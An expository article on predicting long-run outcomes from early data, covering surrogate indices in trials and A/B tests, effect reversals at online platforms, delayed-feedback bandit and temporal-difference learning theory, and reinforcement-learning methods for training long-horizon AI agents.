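In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated this kind of test on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics, using several sets of surrogates and several prediction methods. Whichever method they used, the index underestimated positive long-run effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. If yearly incomes in a trial had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be an underestimate of $50 per person per year.

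The researchers suggest two causes for the errors in the estimated effects, missing surrogates and flaws in the prediction model. The job-training results fit the first explanation, since the index estimate rose towards the true effect as the researchers added more early data. The errors were no smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the older records, which is more evidence that good prediction is not enough to estimate long-run effects accurately.

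Bernard and colleagues propose treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. This is sensible for a program similar to the nine they studied, but an average is weak evidence about any one program, and the lender's index gave estimates that were too optimistic for both offers.

The index's standard errors were, on average, 52% as large as those from the real long-run results. This can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Suppose a trial that waited for the real outcome would have a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. The index's standard error would be 0.026, and a typical bias of 0.05 would be almost twice that. A 95% confidence interval would then contain the true effect only about half the time.

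### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Online platforms can test surrogates on many more experiments, but over much shorter periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 200 randomized tests that compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms with the existing ones. They predicted each user's average daily result over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. They then checked whether Netflix would have launched the same versions based on these predictions as on the actual 63-day results, assuming that it launches those with a statistically significant improvement.

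The two-week and two-month decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched on the two-week forecast, 79% also passed at two months, but these were only 65% of all the versions that passed at two months. These figures imply that only about one version in ten passed, so never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. For every 1,000 versions, Netflix would have used the forecast to launch about 62 of the 96 that passed at two months, along with 17 that didn't. None of the launches in the data would have been significantly harmful at two months.

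Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests than longer tests to achieve the same gains. Since it could run up to four times as many two-week tests in the same time, they conclude that the shorter tests are probably worth it.

The test is easier than predicting results years ahead because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, and effects that take longer than two months to appear can't influence the comparison. The test supports using two weeks of data to predict two-month results, but it provides no evidence about whether subscribers stay for a year.

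### Changes that stay in place

The standard index estimates the long-run effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does, such as a job-training program. It leaves out any effect of continued exposure, which matters for changes that platforms usually keep, such as a new ranking algorithm. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the method to permanent changes by using the early measures and the treatment to predict the next period's measures, then repeating this step until the date of interest. In two experiments on the social platform WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced bias by 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods.

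Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found evidence against the standard assumptions of surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If both held, the formula linking customers' early behavior to their later behavior should match the formula linking the early effects of changes to their later effects, but the two differed significantly.

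Their alternative is to learn directly from past experiments. For each new test, they find earlier ones whose effects looked similar in the first 20 days and use them to predict the effect on day 55. This does not require Prentice's condition, but it needs many completed experiments that resemble the new one, and it can't predict further ahead than those experiments ran.

### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

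The most serious failure is a reversal, where a change looks good early and turns out to be harmful, or the other way around. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the participants thought reversals were rare. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find a single experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

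The participants also found that the early effect on the measure a company cares about is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. They usually preferred it to a complicated index because managers want to know why a number changed. However, they mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decisions as the long-run effect, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect correctly.

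They named three kinds of change where reversals are more common. These are changes to the quality or relevance of content, attempts to get more money from game players that drive them away, and changes to prices. The paper describes several cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from one random group's feed | Activity was higher after one month, with about 0.4% more items shown | Activity was lower after two years |
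| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Time spent on the app fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

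In each case, the early measure counted activity that people later reduced or increased for a reason the measure did not capture. Facebook's quality rules mainly targeted clickbait and pages full of ads. If Facebook had chosen its rules by one month of activity, it would have removed the quality rules.

An effect can also change size without changing direction. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more ads were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A company that weighed two months of lost listening against the extra advertising income could make the wrong decision even if it got the direction right.

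### Rare, or rarely observed

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. The participants suspected that published work exaggerates the number of reversals because reversals make interesting stories. But there are reasons to think that companies miss some.

Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months. Long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve many of them for their most important changes. Teams also tend to stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction. Experiments that run for a year are therefore not a typical sample, and few of them test changes that looked bad at the start.

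Even a typical sample would have to be large to show that reversals are rare. If a company followed 30 randomly chosen changes for a year and saw no reversals, the true share of changes that reverse could still be almost 10%. Microsoft's finding also covers only experiments in which both the early and the late effect were statistically significant, so it would miss a gain that turned into a small or uncertain loss.

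Reversals can be rare among the changes a platform tests but common among those it launches. Suppose a platform tests 1,000 changes, of which 20 raise activity early and lower it later. Of the other 980, 10% raise activity permanently. If the platform launches every change that raises activity early, it launches 118, and 17% of them will do harm. The 2% reversal rate is an assumption, but the workshop's examples suggest that such changes exist and that choosing changes by their early activity favors them.

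The experts' judgment is good evidence that the effect of a typical small change rarely reverses within a few months. It is much weaker evidence about launches that affect content quality, or about effects that take years to appear.

### Checking a surrogate

Cancer researchers test a surrogate by comparing past randomized trials, a method described in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival. The closer the points are to a line, the better the surrogate has predicted the effect on survival. Many measures that predict how individual patients will do fail this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* attributes this to direct effects of treatment, other causes that influence both the surrogate and the outcome, and changes doctors make to treatment in response to the surrogate.

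A single trial is not enough to reject a surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which diagnoses of advanced cancer were a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced diagnoses but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Some trials will therefore find a significant effect on the surrogate but not on deaths, even when the surrogate is valid.

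Comparing early and late effects across experiments can also mislead, because chance affects both results for the same people. If a treated group happens to include unusually active users, its activity will look higher in both the first week and the sixth month. An analyst could then find a strong link between early and late effects in experiments where the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's users into two random halves and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that chance differences in the two results are unrelated.

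A surrogate that passes these checks is most trustworthy for changes similar to those it was learned from. The experts agreed that surrogates generally work well only within one class of experiment, so a surrogate learned from notification tests may mislead a company about ranking changes. Surrogates can also become outdated, especially when teams start to optimize for them. One participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 activity.

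Only long experiments can show that this has happened. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few are very valuable for checking a surrogate, although learning a new surrogate takes many more. A company would learn most by choosing some of its long experiments at random from ordinary changes, including ones that looked slightly harmful at first, because few of its existing long experiments test such changes.

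The lender could follow the test groups for both offers for the full 24 months before using early missed payments to judge new versions of those offers. If it later wanted to test longer repayment terms, it would need another 24-month check, because a longer term could affect defaults in ways that neither offer did.

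## Learning from rewards that arrive late

A lender that tests two loan offers for 24 months could use the results as they arrive, giving more new borrowers the offer that is doing better. The task then changes from predicting outcomes to choosing actions. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher reward.

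Late rewards make learning hard for two reasons. One is the delay itself, because a lender makes thousands of loans before it knows how the first one ended. The other is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. A lender that makes one decision per loan faces only the delay, while a start-up founder who makes thousands of decisions and gets one payoff after ten years faces both problems.

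### 36,500 loans before the first result

Researchers study delayed rewards using the bandit problem. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Its regret is the total reward it would have earned by always picking the best single action, minus the total it actually earned.

Suppose the lender chooses between its ordinary loan, with a 24-month default rate of 8.5%, and the offer with smaller first installments, with a rate of 9.6%. It doesn't know either rate. If it makes 50 loans a day, it makes 36,500 loans before it sees the first 24-month outcome. With no evidence for either offer, it splits the loans evenly. Of the 18,250 borrowers who get the smaller first installments, about 200 more default than would have with the ordinary loan.

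Results then arrive at 50 a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 10,700 final outcomes for each offer. Collecting them takes another 14 months, during which the lender keeps splitting its loans between the two offers. By the time it can choose, its regret is about 320 extra defaults. About 120 of these would occur even if every result came at once, because the lender has to try both offers to tell them apart. The delay adds the other 200.

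Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved a general version of this sum for rewards that come from fixed distributions:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum of Δᵢ × Gᵢ over all actions

Δᵢ is how much worse action *i* is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for that action at any one time. The method works with any ordinary bandit algorithm and stores incoming results in a separate queue for each action. When the algorithm picks an action, it immediately receives a stored result for that action if there is one. Otherwise, the method repeats the action in the real world until a result for it arrives.

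For the lender, this could mean giving everyone the smaller installments for two years, which would add about 400 defaults instead of 200. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay term by a factor equal to the number of actions. Its method gives equal shares to all actions that could still be the best, as the lender did with its even split. Apart from logarithmic factors, the result matches the known lower bound, so no other method can have a much better guarantee.

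The lender takes this loss once, whether it lends for five years or fifty. The loss depends on the number of loans per day and the length of the delay, and hardly at all on how often the lender updates the model. Updating monthly instead of daily would leave at most about 1,500 results waiting for the next update, compared with 36,500 that haven't arrived yet.

### When the best action can change

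The 200 defaults are a one-off cost only if the two default rates stay the same. Researchers also study an adversarial setting, where rewards may change in any way, including the way that misleads the learner most. Joulani and colleagues handle it by running many copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for the result before it makes another. If *f*(*n*) is the guaranteed limit on regret over *n* rounds without delay, and at most *G* results are outstanding at once, the new limit is

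(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1))

Limits of this kind usually grow with the square root of *n*, so the delay multiplies the limit by √(*G* + 1), or about 190 for the lender.

Later work found a smaller limit. As Schlisselberg and colleagues summarize it, the best achievable regret with *K* actions and *T* rounds is of the order

√(*KT*) + √*D*

where *D* is the sum of all the delays. Delay therefore adds a term here too, but the term keeps growing. With a constant delay of *d* rounds, *D* is about *dT*, and the delay costs about √(*d*/*T*) per round. Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.45 for the lender after ten years, on a scale where a default costs 1 and a repaid loan costs 0. A guarantee that weak is useless to a lender whose default rate is below 10%. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take 200 years.

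Real lending falls between the two settings because default rates drift during a two-year wait, but nobody sets them to defeat the lender. The one-off penalty is therefore too optimistic an estimate, and the adversarial limit is too pessimistic.

### When early results help

The lender can get some information before the two years are up. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) studied when an early observation reduces the harm from delay. In their model, each action immediately leads to one of *S* states, which the learner can see. The loss arrives *d* rounds later and depends on the action only through the state. A medical check-up, for example, may give an early sign of whether a treatment works.

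Whether early observations help depends on the link between states and losses. If that link can change arbitrarily, they don't improve the guarantee, and regret grows like √((*K* + *d*)*T*). If each state always leads to losses from the same distribution, regret grows like √((*K* + min(*S*, *d*))*T*). For a lender that can sort its new loans into ten states, this replaces 36,502 with 12 inside the square root, so in the very long run the limit on regret is about 55 times smaller. If there are at least as many states as rounds of delay, the observations don't help, because the learner must learn the average loss for each state separately.

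The fixed link between states and losses corresponds to the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index. The requirement that the action affect the loss only through the state corresponds to surrogacy, which the smaller first installments violated.

Early observations can't remove the wait, because the method replaces a missing loss with the average for its state only once it has at least *d* final results for that state. Until then, it waits for the real loss. With 50 loans a day and ten equally common states, the lender would need 20 years of loans to collect 36,500 results for each state, plus two years for the last results to arrive. It could use a rougher average much sooner, since a few thousand results are enough to estimate a default rate fairly well, but it would lose the guarantee and still need some finished loans from every state.

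### One payoff after ten years

In the bandit problem, each result belongs to one decision, but in most longer tasks a result follows a sequence of decisions. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies tasks of several steps in which the losses from a whole attempt arrive late. If the learner eventually sees the loss that every possible action would have produced, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the sum of the number of attempts and the total delay.

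In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel raised a more extreme case. A founder may get a billion dollars once in ten years, yet people can tell along the way whether they are making progress. Patel asked how an AI system could do that. Sutton, who developed many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, answered with the example of chess. A player's goal is to win, but the player can learn from capturing a piece by using a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. Capturing the piece raises the estimate, and the rise immediately reinforces the move.

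The simplest way to learn such estimates is to wait for complete outcomes. Once an attempt ends, the learner goes back to each situation *s* that occurred in it and moves its estimate *V*(*s*) part of the way towards the total reward *G* that followed:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*G* − *V*(*s*)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Researchers call this Monte Carlo learning.

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) analyzed an alternative that learns from the difference between two successive predictions. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 75% when asked on Tuesday, the method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. The modern form of the rule also includes any reward *r* received on the way and a discount factor γ:

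*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s*′ is the next situation. The final outcome in the Monte Carlo rule has given way to the next prediction.

Suppose a learner values a start-up that has only a prototype at $20 million, a 2% chance of a billion-dollar payoff. It values one that has closed a large funding round at $100 million, a 10% chance. In year two, a start-up with a prototype closes such a round. Nobody has been paid yet, so *r* is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting (γ = 1), the new value of a prototype is

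20 + 0.1 × (0 + 100 − 20) = $28 million

The $80 million increase between the two situations can also serve as a signal to repeat the decisions that led to the funding round, eight years before the start-up pays anything.

A learner that waited for complete outcomes would change its estimate only in year ten. It would raise the value of a prototype to $118 million if the start-up succeeded and lower it to $18 million if it failed. With a 10% chance of success, the average is $28 million, the same as before. Temporal-difference learning makes the same change on average, but earlier and without being affected by luck in the last eight years.

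Sutton illustrates this advantage with a board game. A player reaches a position they have never seen before, then one that has led to a loss 90% of the time in their long experience, but this time they win. A method that uses complete outcomes would rate the new position as winning. Temporal-difference learning would rate it as nearly as bad as the familiar position it led to, which is probably right.

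### Where the value of a funding round comes from

The update in year two was useful only because the learner had already estimated that a funding round was worth $100 million. It could make that estimate only from start-ups that had closed such a round and later succeeded or failed.

Suppose no start-up in the learner's records has finished. If the learner's initial guess is $20 million for every situation, closing a funding round doesn't change its estimates, because the difference between them is zero. If its initial guess for a funding round is instead $500 million, the first update raises the value of a prototype from $20 million to $68 million. After ten start-ups have moved from prototype to funding round, that value is $333 million. The gap between the two estimates has shrunk from $480 million to $167 million because the learner has moved its prototype estimate toward its own guess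 for a funding round, not because it has learned how start-ups turn out.

The simplest temporal-difference rule learns little from the first finished case. Sutton simulated walks along a row of five positions, moving left or right at random until they left the row, and trained a learner to predict the chance of leaving on the right. All the predictions started at 50%. If the first walk ended on the right, the rule changed only the prediction for the last position before the exit. Each repeat of the same walk extended the change one position further back. A learner that records the whole sequence can avoid this delay by updating the last position first and working backwards.

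Another remedy, TD(λ), also changes the predictions for earlier positions, multiplying the change by λ for each step back. Setting λ to 1 gives the same result as learning from complete outcomes, and setting it to 0 gives the simplest rule. Sutton compared seven values of λ on 100 sets of ten walks. Learning from complete outcomes (λ = 1) did worst, whether the learner saw each set once or many times. The best λ was about 0.3 when the learner saw each set once and 0 when it saw each set repeatedly.

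He also proved that, for a simple class of models, the predictions converge on average to the correct ones from any initial guess. The proof assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one and that the learner keeps seeing finished sequences. When start-ups take ten years to reach an outcome, the initial guess could therefore influence decisions for decades.

Temporal-difference learning relies on assumptions similar to those of the surrogate index. Each update treats the present situation as if it held everything from the past that matters for the final reward. Sutton gives a case where this fails. Suppose the familiar bad position leads to defeat unless the new position came before it, in which case it always leads to victory. The method would still rate the new position as bad. The opposite error occurs when a founder closes a funding round by inflating the company's revenue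 figures, because the method rates that round as valuable as any other. Including the inflation in the description of the situation would solve the problem, but only if the learner can detect it.

The estimated value of a funding round can also become outdated. A learner that relies on finished ten-year cases estimates what a round was worth to start-ups founded at least ten years ago. If investors now fund weaker companies, that estimate is too high, as an old surrogate index would be.

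### Discounting and shorter horizons

Many methods reduce the influence of distant rewards by discounting them. A reward *k* steps in the future counts for only γ^*k* of its size, so the learner maximizes

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, and it reduces the noise from events far in the future. Some discounting is also sensible in business, because money now is worth more than money later.

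But the wrong discount can change the decision. Suppose the learner takes monthly steps with γ = 0.99, a discount of about 11% a year. In year two, after the funding round, someone offers $50 million for the company. The 10% chance of a billion dollars eight years later is worth $100 million without discounting but $38 million with it, so the learner sells. With daily steps and the same γ, that chance would be worth a tiny fraction of a cent. A daily learner needs γ = 0.99967 to match the monthly one. Splitting a task into shorter steps without raising γ makes the learner discount later rewards much more heavily.

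Developers can also shorten the horizon by training on short segments of longer recordings. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives small examples where this fails however much data the learner has. In one, a greedy action earns 1 point at every step, but taking it even once leads to a penalty after the segment ends. With ten steps and a penalty of 50, always taking it scores 10 within the segment and −40 overall, while never taking it scores 0. In another, the first action decides the final reward, but every training segment begins after that action and ends before the reward. The segments from good and bad attempts are then identical, so no method trained only on these segments can determine which first action was better.

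These cases were designed to fail, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But the greedy example has the same structure as a loan with smaller first installments, which looks good for six months and bad after 24.

### Spreading the final reward over earlier steps

A learner can divide the final reward among the actions that contributed to it, instead of estimating future rewards from each situation. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this with a network that predicts the final reward at each step as it processes an attempt. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the immediate reward for that step's action.

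Suppose a start-up's predicted payoff starts at $20 million. It rises to $30 million when the founder hires a strong engineer, falls to $25 million when the product launches late and rises to $100 million after a funding round. The start-up eventually pays $1 billion. If each step's reward is the change in predicted payoff, the rewards are $10 million for the hire, −$5 million for the late launch, $75 million for the funding round and $900 million for the remaining steps. Together with the initial $20 million, they add up to the final $1 billion.

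Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that dividing the reward doesn't change which strategy is best, because each attempt's total stays the same. This holds even if the network divides the reward badly, though learning is then slower. If the division is perfect, the expected future reward is zero at every step, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards for each action.

The RUDDER paper tested its method on three artificial tasks with long delays. In one, an agent could defuse a bomb for a 50% chance of a large reward at the end, or run away and collect small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned to go to the bomb faster than the other methods at every delay, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

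RUDDER's gains were smaller on 52 Atari video games in which the researchers gave the reward only at the end. It learned faster than a standard method on 32 games and more slowly on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. The improvement was considerable on four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, but they averaged only three training runs per game. They also warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can assign rewards to actions that did nothing to earn them.

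RUDDER needs finished attempts as much as temporal-difference learning does, because its network learns to predict the final reward only from attempts that have one. It could learn from a database of old start-ups, but not from a new kind of company whose final outcomes nobody has seen yet.

### What longer horizons do to errors

Complete outcomes are noisier the further away they are. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyzes a chain of choices in which one wrong choice ends the attempt with no reward. If the learner makes the right choice 90% of the time, about one attempt in 194 succeeds over 50 steps, and one in 37,600 succeeds over 100 steps. The number of attempts needed to estimate the value of an early choice therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps left. The paper recommends a learned value function that predicts the logarithm of the value, because each step then adds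 a moderate amount to the estimate instead of multiplying a tiny number. It predicts that such a function will be superior at long horizons, but this is still to be tested.

Learning from the next prediction avoids most of this noise, but it passes errors from one step to the next. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The paper compared a learner that uses the next prediction after one step of real rewards with one that uses it after 64 steps. On the longest lock, an error passes through about 4,096 updates with the one-step method and 64 with the 64-step method.

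As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Both learners had similar temporal-difference errors, meaning that their successive predictions agreed about equally well. But the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and this gap grew with distance from the end. A developer who monitored only the agreement between successive predictions would have missed the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

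Park and colleagues then trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest one, which involved moving eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks, but not enough to master them. Using real rewards over several steps before each prediction helped substantially on many tasks. So did splitting the strategy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them, though on different tasks.

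Only the method that combined both changes made real progress on all four tasks, and it did not master all of them. It also assumes that the recorded actions are nearly optimal over short stretches, which may be false for the decisions of a start-up or a loan officer.

This is strong evidence that more data alone doesn't solve the problem of long horizons, because the researchers had removed other obstacles, such as gaps in the recordings and the need to interpret camera images. It doesn't show how delays in calendar time affect learning, since a simulator can produce a thousand more attempts whenever the researchers need them.

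Using real rewards for more steps reduces accumulated bias but increases variance, as *Transitive RL* (2025) points out. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when training language models, where a method without a value function needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

*Transitive RL* proposes a way to avoid the trade-off for tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. It estimates the value of a long route from the values of its two halves, and the value of each half in the same way. A route of 4,096 steps needs only 12 rounds of halving, so errors pass through far fewer updates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains the short pieces first and builds up from them, which gave more precise long-range estimates than choosing the pieces at random. By itself, this procedure only estimates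 how well the recorded behavior did. To find better routes by combining parts of different recordings, the method still has to pass values along over several steps at a time.

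## How AI agents are trained for long tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or searching the web. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one, until it finishes or runs out of time. Training repeats four steps:

1. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug in a program.
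2. The agent makes several attempts. The record of one attempt, with every action and its result, is its trajectory.
3. A checker scores each attempt, usually at the end. For the bug, it can run automated tests and give 1 point if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely.

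Researchers often use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (the attempt's score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm can't distinguish a decisive action from a redundant one, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If ten of the 50 steps in a successful attempt were pointless, the algorithm still reinforces all 50. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 92% of groups of eight when the agent completes the task 1% of the time.

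### Steps, running time and waiting time

A task can be long because it needs many steps, because it takes hours to run, or because nobody knows the result until long after the agent has finished.

| Task | Steps | Running time | Wait for the result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the code of a research paper | About 730 | About 9 hours | None, if a checker can score the code |
| Deciding on one loan application | Perhaps 10 | A few minutes | 24 months |
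| Running a start-up | Many thousands | Ten years | None, since the payoff ends the task |

Research on "long-horizon agents" is mostly about tasks that take many steps or a long time to run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires, so the loan decision would count as short. The survey finds that a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by creating signals for individual steps. These signals help identify which actions were useful, but they can't replace an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

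The loan decision is hard to train on even though it has few steps. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from attempts by the current model or one very close to it, but a loan's final outcome arrives many model versions after the decision.

### How long the tasks are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

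The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

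Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Long tasks are expensive to measure. Timing three experts on a 27-hour task takes 81 hours of skilled work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test set had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long they take humans. The best estimate for one leading model was then about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

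Tasks without a checkable answer also need human graders. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, as Kinniment and colleagues found, but from a lower level.

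A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can take over any 27-hour job. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is harder to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that tasks with neat instructions and a clear finish are a poor guide to ordinary work. It does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because the estimates were extrapolated from a broader index of benchmarks.

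### Raising the time limit in stages

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the code behind machine-learning papers. Each attempt, in which the agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs experiments, can take more than 12 hours. If each round of training had to wait for the previous one to finish, 100 rounds of 12-hour attempts would take 50 days.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of long trajectories from a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The trajectories were too long for their model to process at once, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each piece. They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours per attempt, which they later raised to four hours and then six. The table shows the average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers.

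| Training so far | Score, in percent |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| Plus imitation of long trajectories | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Plus 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Plus 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation added 17 points and reinforcement learning about seven. Imitation alone raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733, so the agent learned to keep working for hours mainly by copying a model that already could. The two gains of 1.4 points could be chance, but the gain from the last stage is more convincing. Reinforcement learning helped less on other benchmarks. On one, the agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, compared with 304 before reinforcement learning.

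A language model acting as a judge supplied the reward. It compared the agent's code with a checklist that another AI agent had written from the paper and its official code. Liu and colleagues tested this setup on three other models. It ranked them in the same order as the benchmark's official judge and human checklists, but it gave higher scores:

| Model | Official judge and checklists | Training judge and checklists |
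|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 60.7 |

The gap grew from 1.4 points for the weakest model to 8.4 for the strongest. If this pattern continues, the training judge will overrate agents more as they improve.

The time limit also affects what the agent can learn. An agent that spends two hours preparing an eight-hour experiment will have little to show when time runs out, so it may score lower than one that writes quick, shallow code. Longer limits reduce this problem, but even the last one was only half of the 12 hours a full task can take. The score measures only how well the code reproduces the paper, whose findings may turn out years later to be wrong.

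### Scores for individual steps

A developer can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. This works best when people can say which steps are correct, as in a mathematical argument. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that process reward models are impractical for agents, because human annotation is very expensive and the right next step often depends on the situation. A value function could also score the steps, but for language models it is often about as large as the agent.

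One method uses the model's own uncertainty to weight an attempt's advantage at each step, giving more weight to steps where the model was confident. Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and two steps, the first with an uncertainty of 0 and the second with an uncertainty of 1. With the simplest setting, the formula gives the first step 2.53 and the second 0.93. In a failed attempt, the confident step gets the larger penalty.

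Wang, Liu and colleagues report substantial gains over GRPO on simulated shopping, household tasks and web research. But confidence is only loosely related to whether a step was useful. An agent may be most confident about routine actions, such as opening a file, that contributed little. The method also takes the final score as given, so if a checker wrongly passes an attempt, training reinforces the confident steps even more strongly.

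### Credit in hindsight

HCAPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, calculates the probability that the model would assign to each of its earlier actions given that the attempt succeeded. In theory, an action deserves credit in proportion to how much this information raises its probability.

Suppose an agent is buying a printer online. It has a 90% chance of clicking "buy" whether or not it knows that this is the right printer, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Its chance of searching for the exact model number is 30% without knowing the outcome and 60% when it knows, so the ratio is 2 and the search gets twice the credit.

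The probability without the outcome is hard to calculate, so HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of all steps in the attempt. For these two steps, that average is 75%. The click then gets 1.2 and the search only 0.8, when the search should get the higher number. A safeguard stops HCAPO from reducing the credit of steps in successful attempts, so the search would probably keep its ordinary credit but get no extra.

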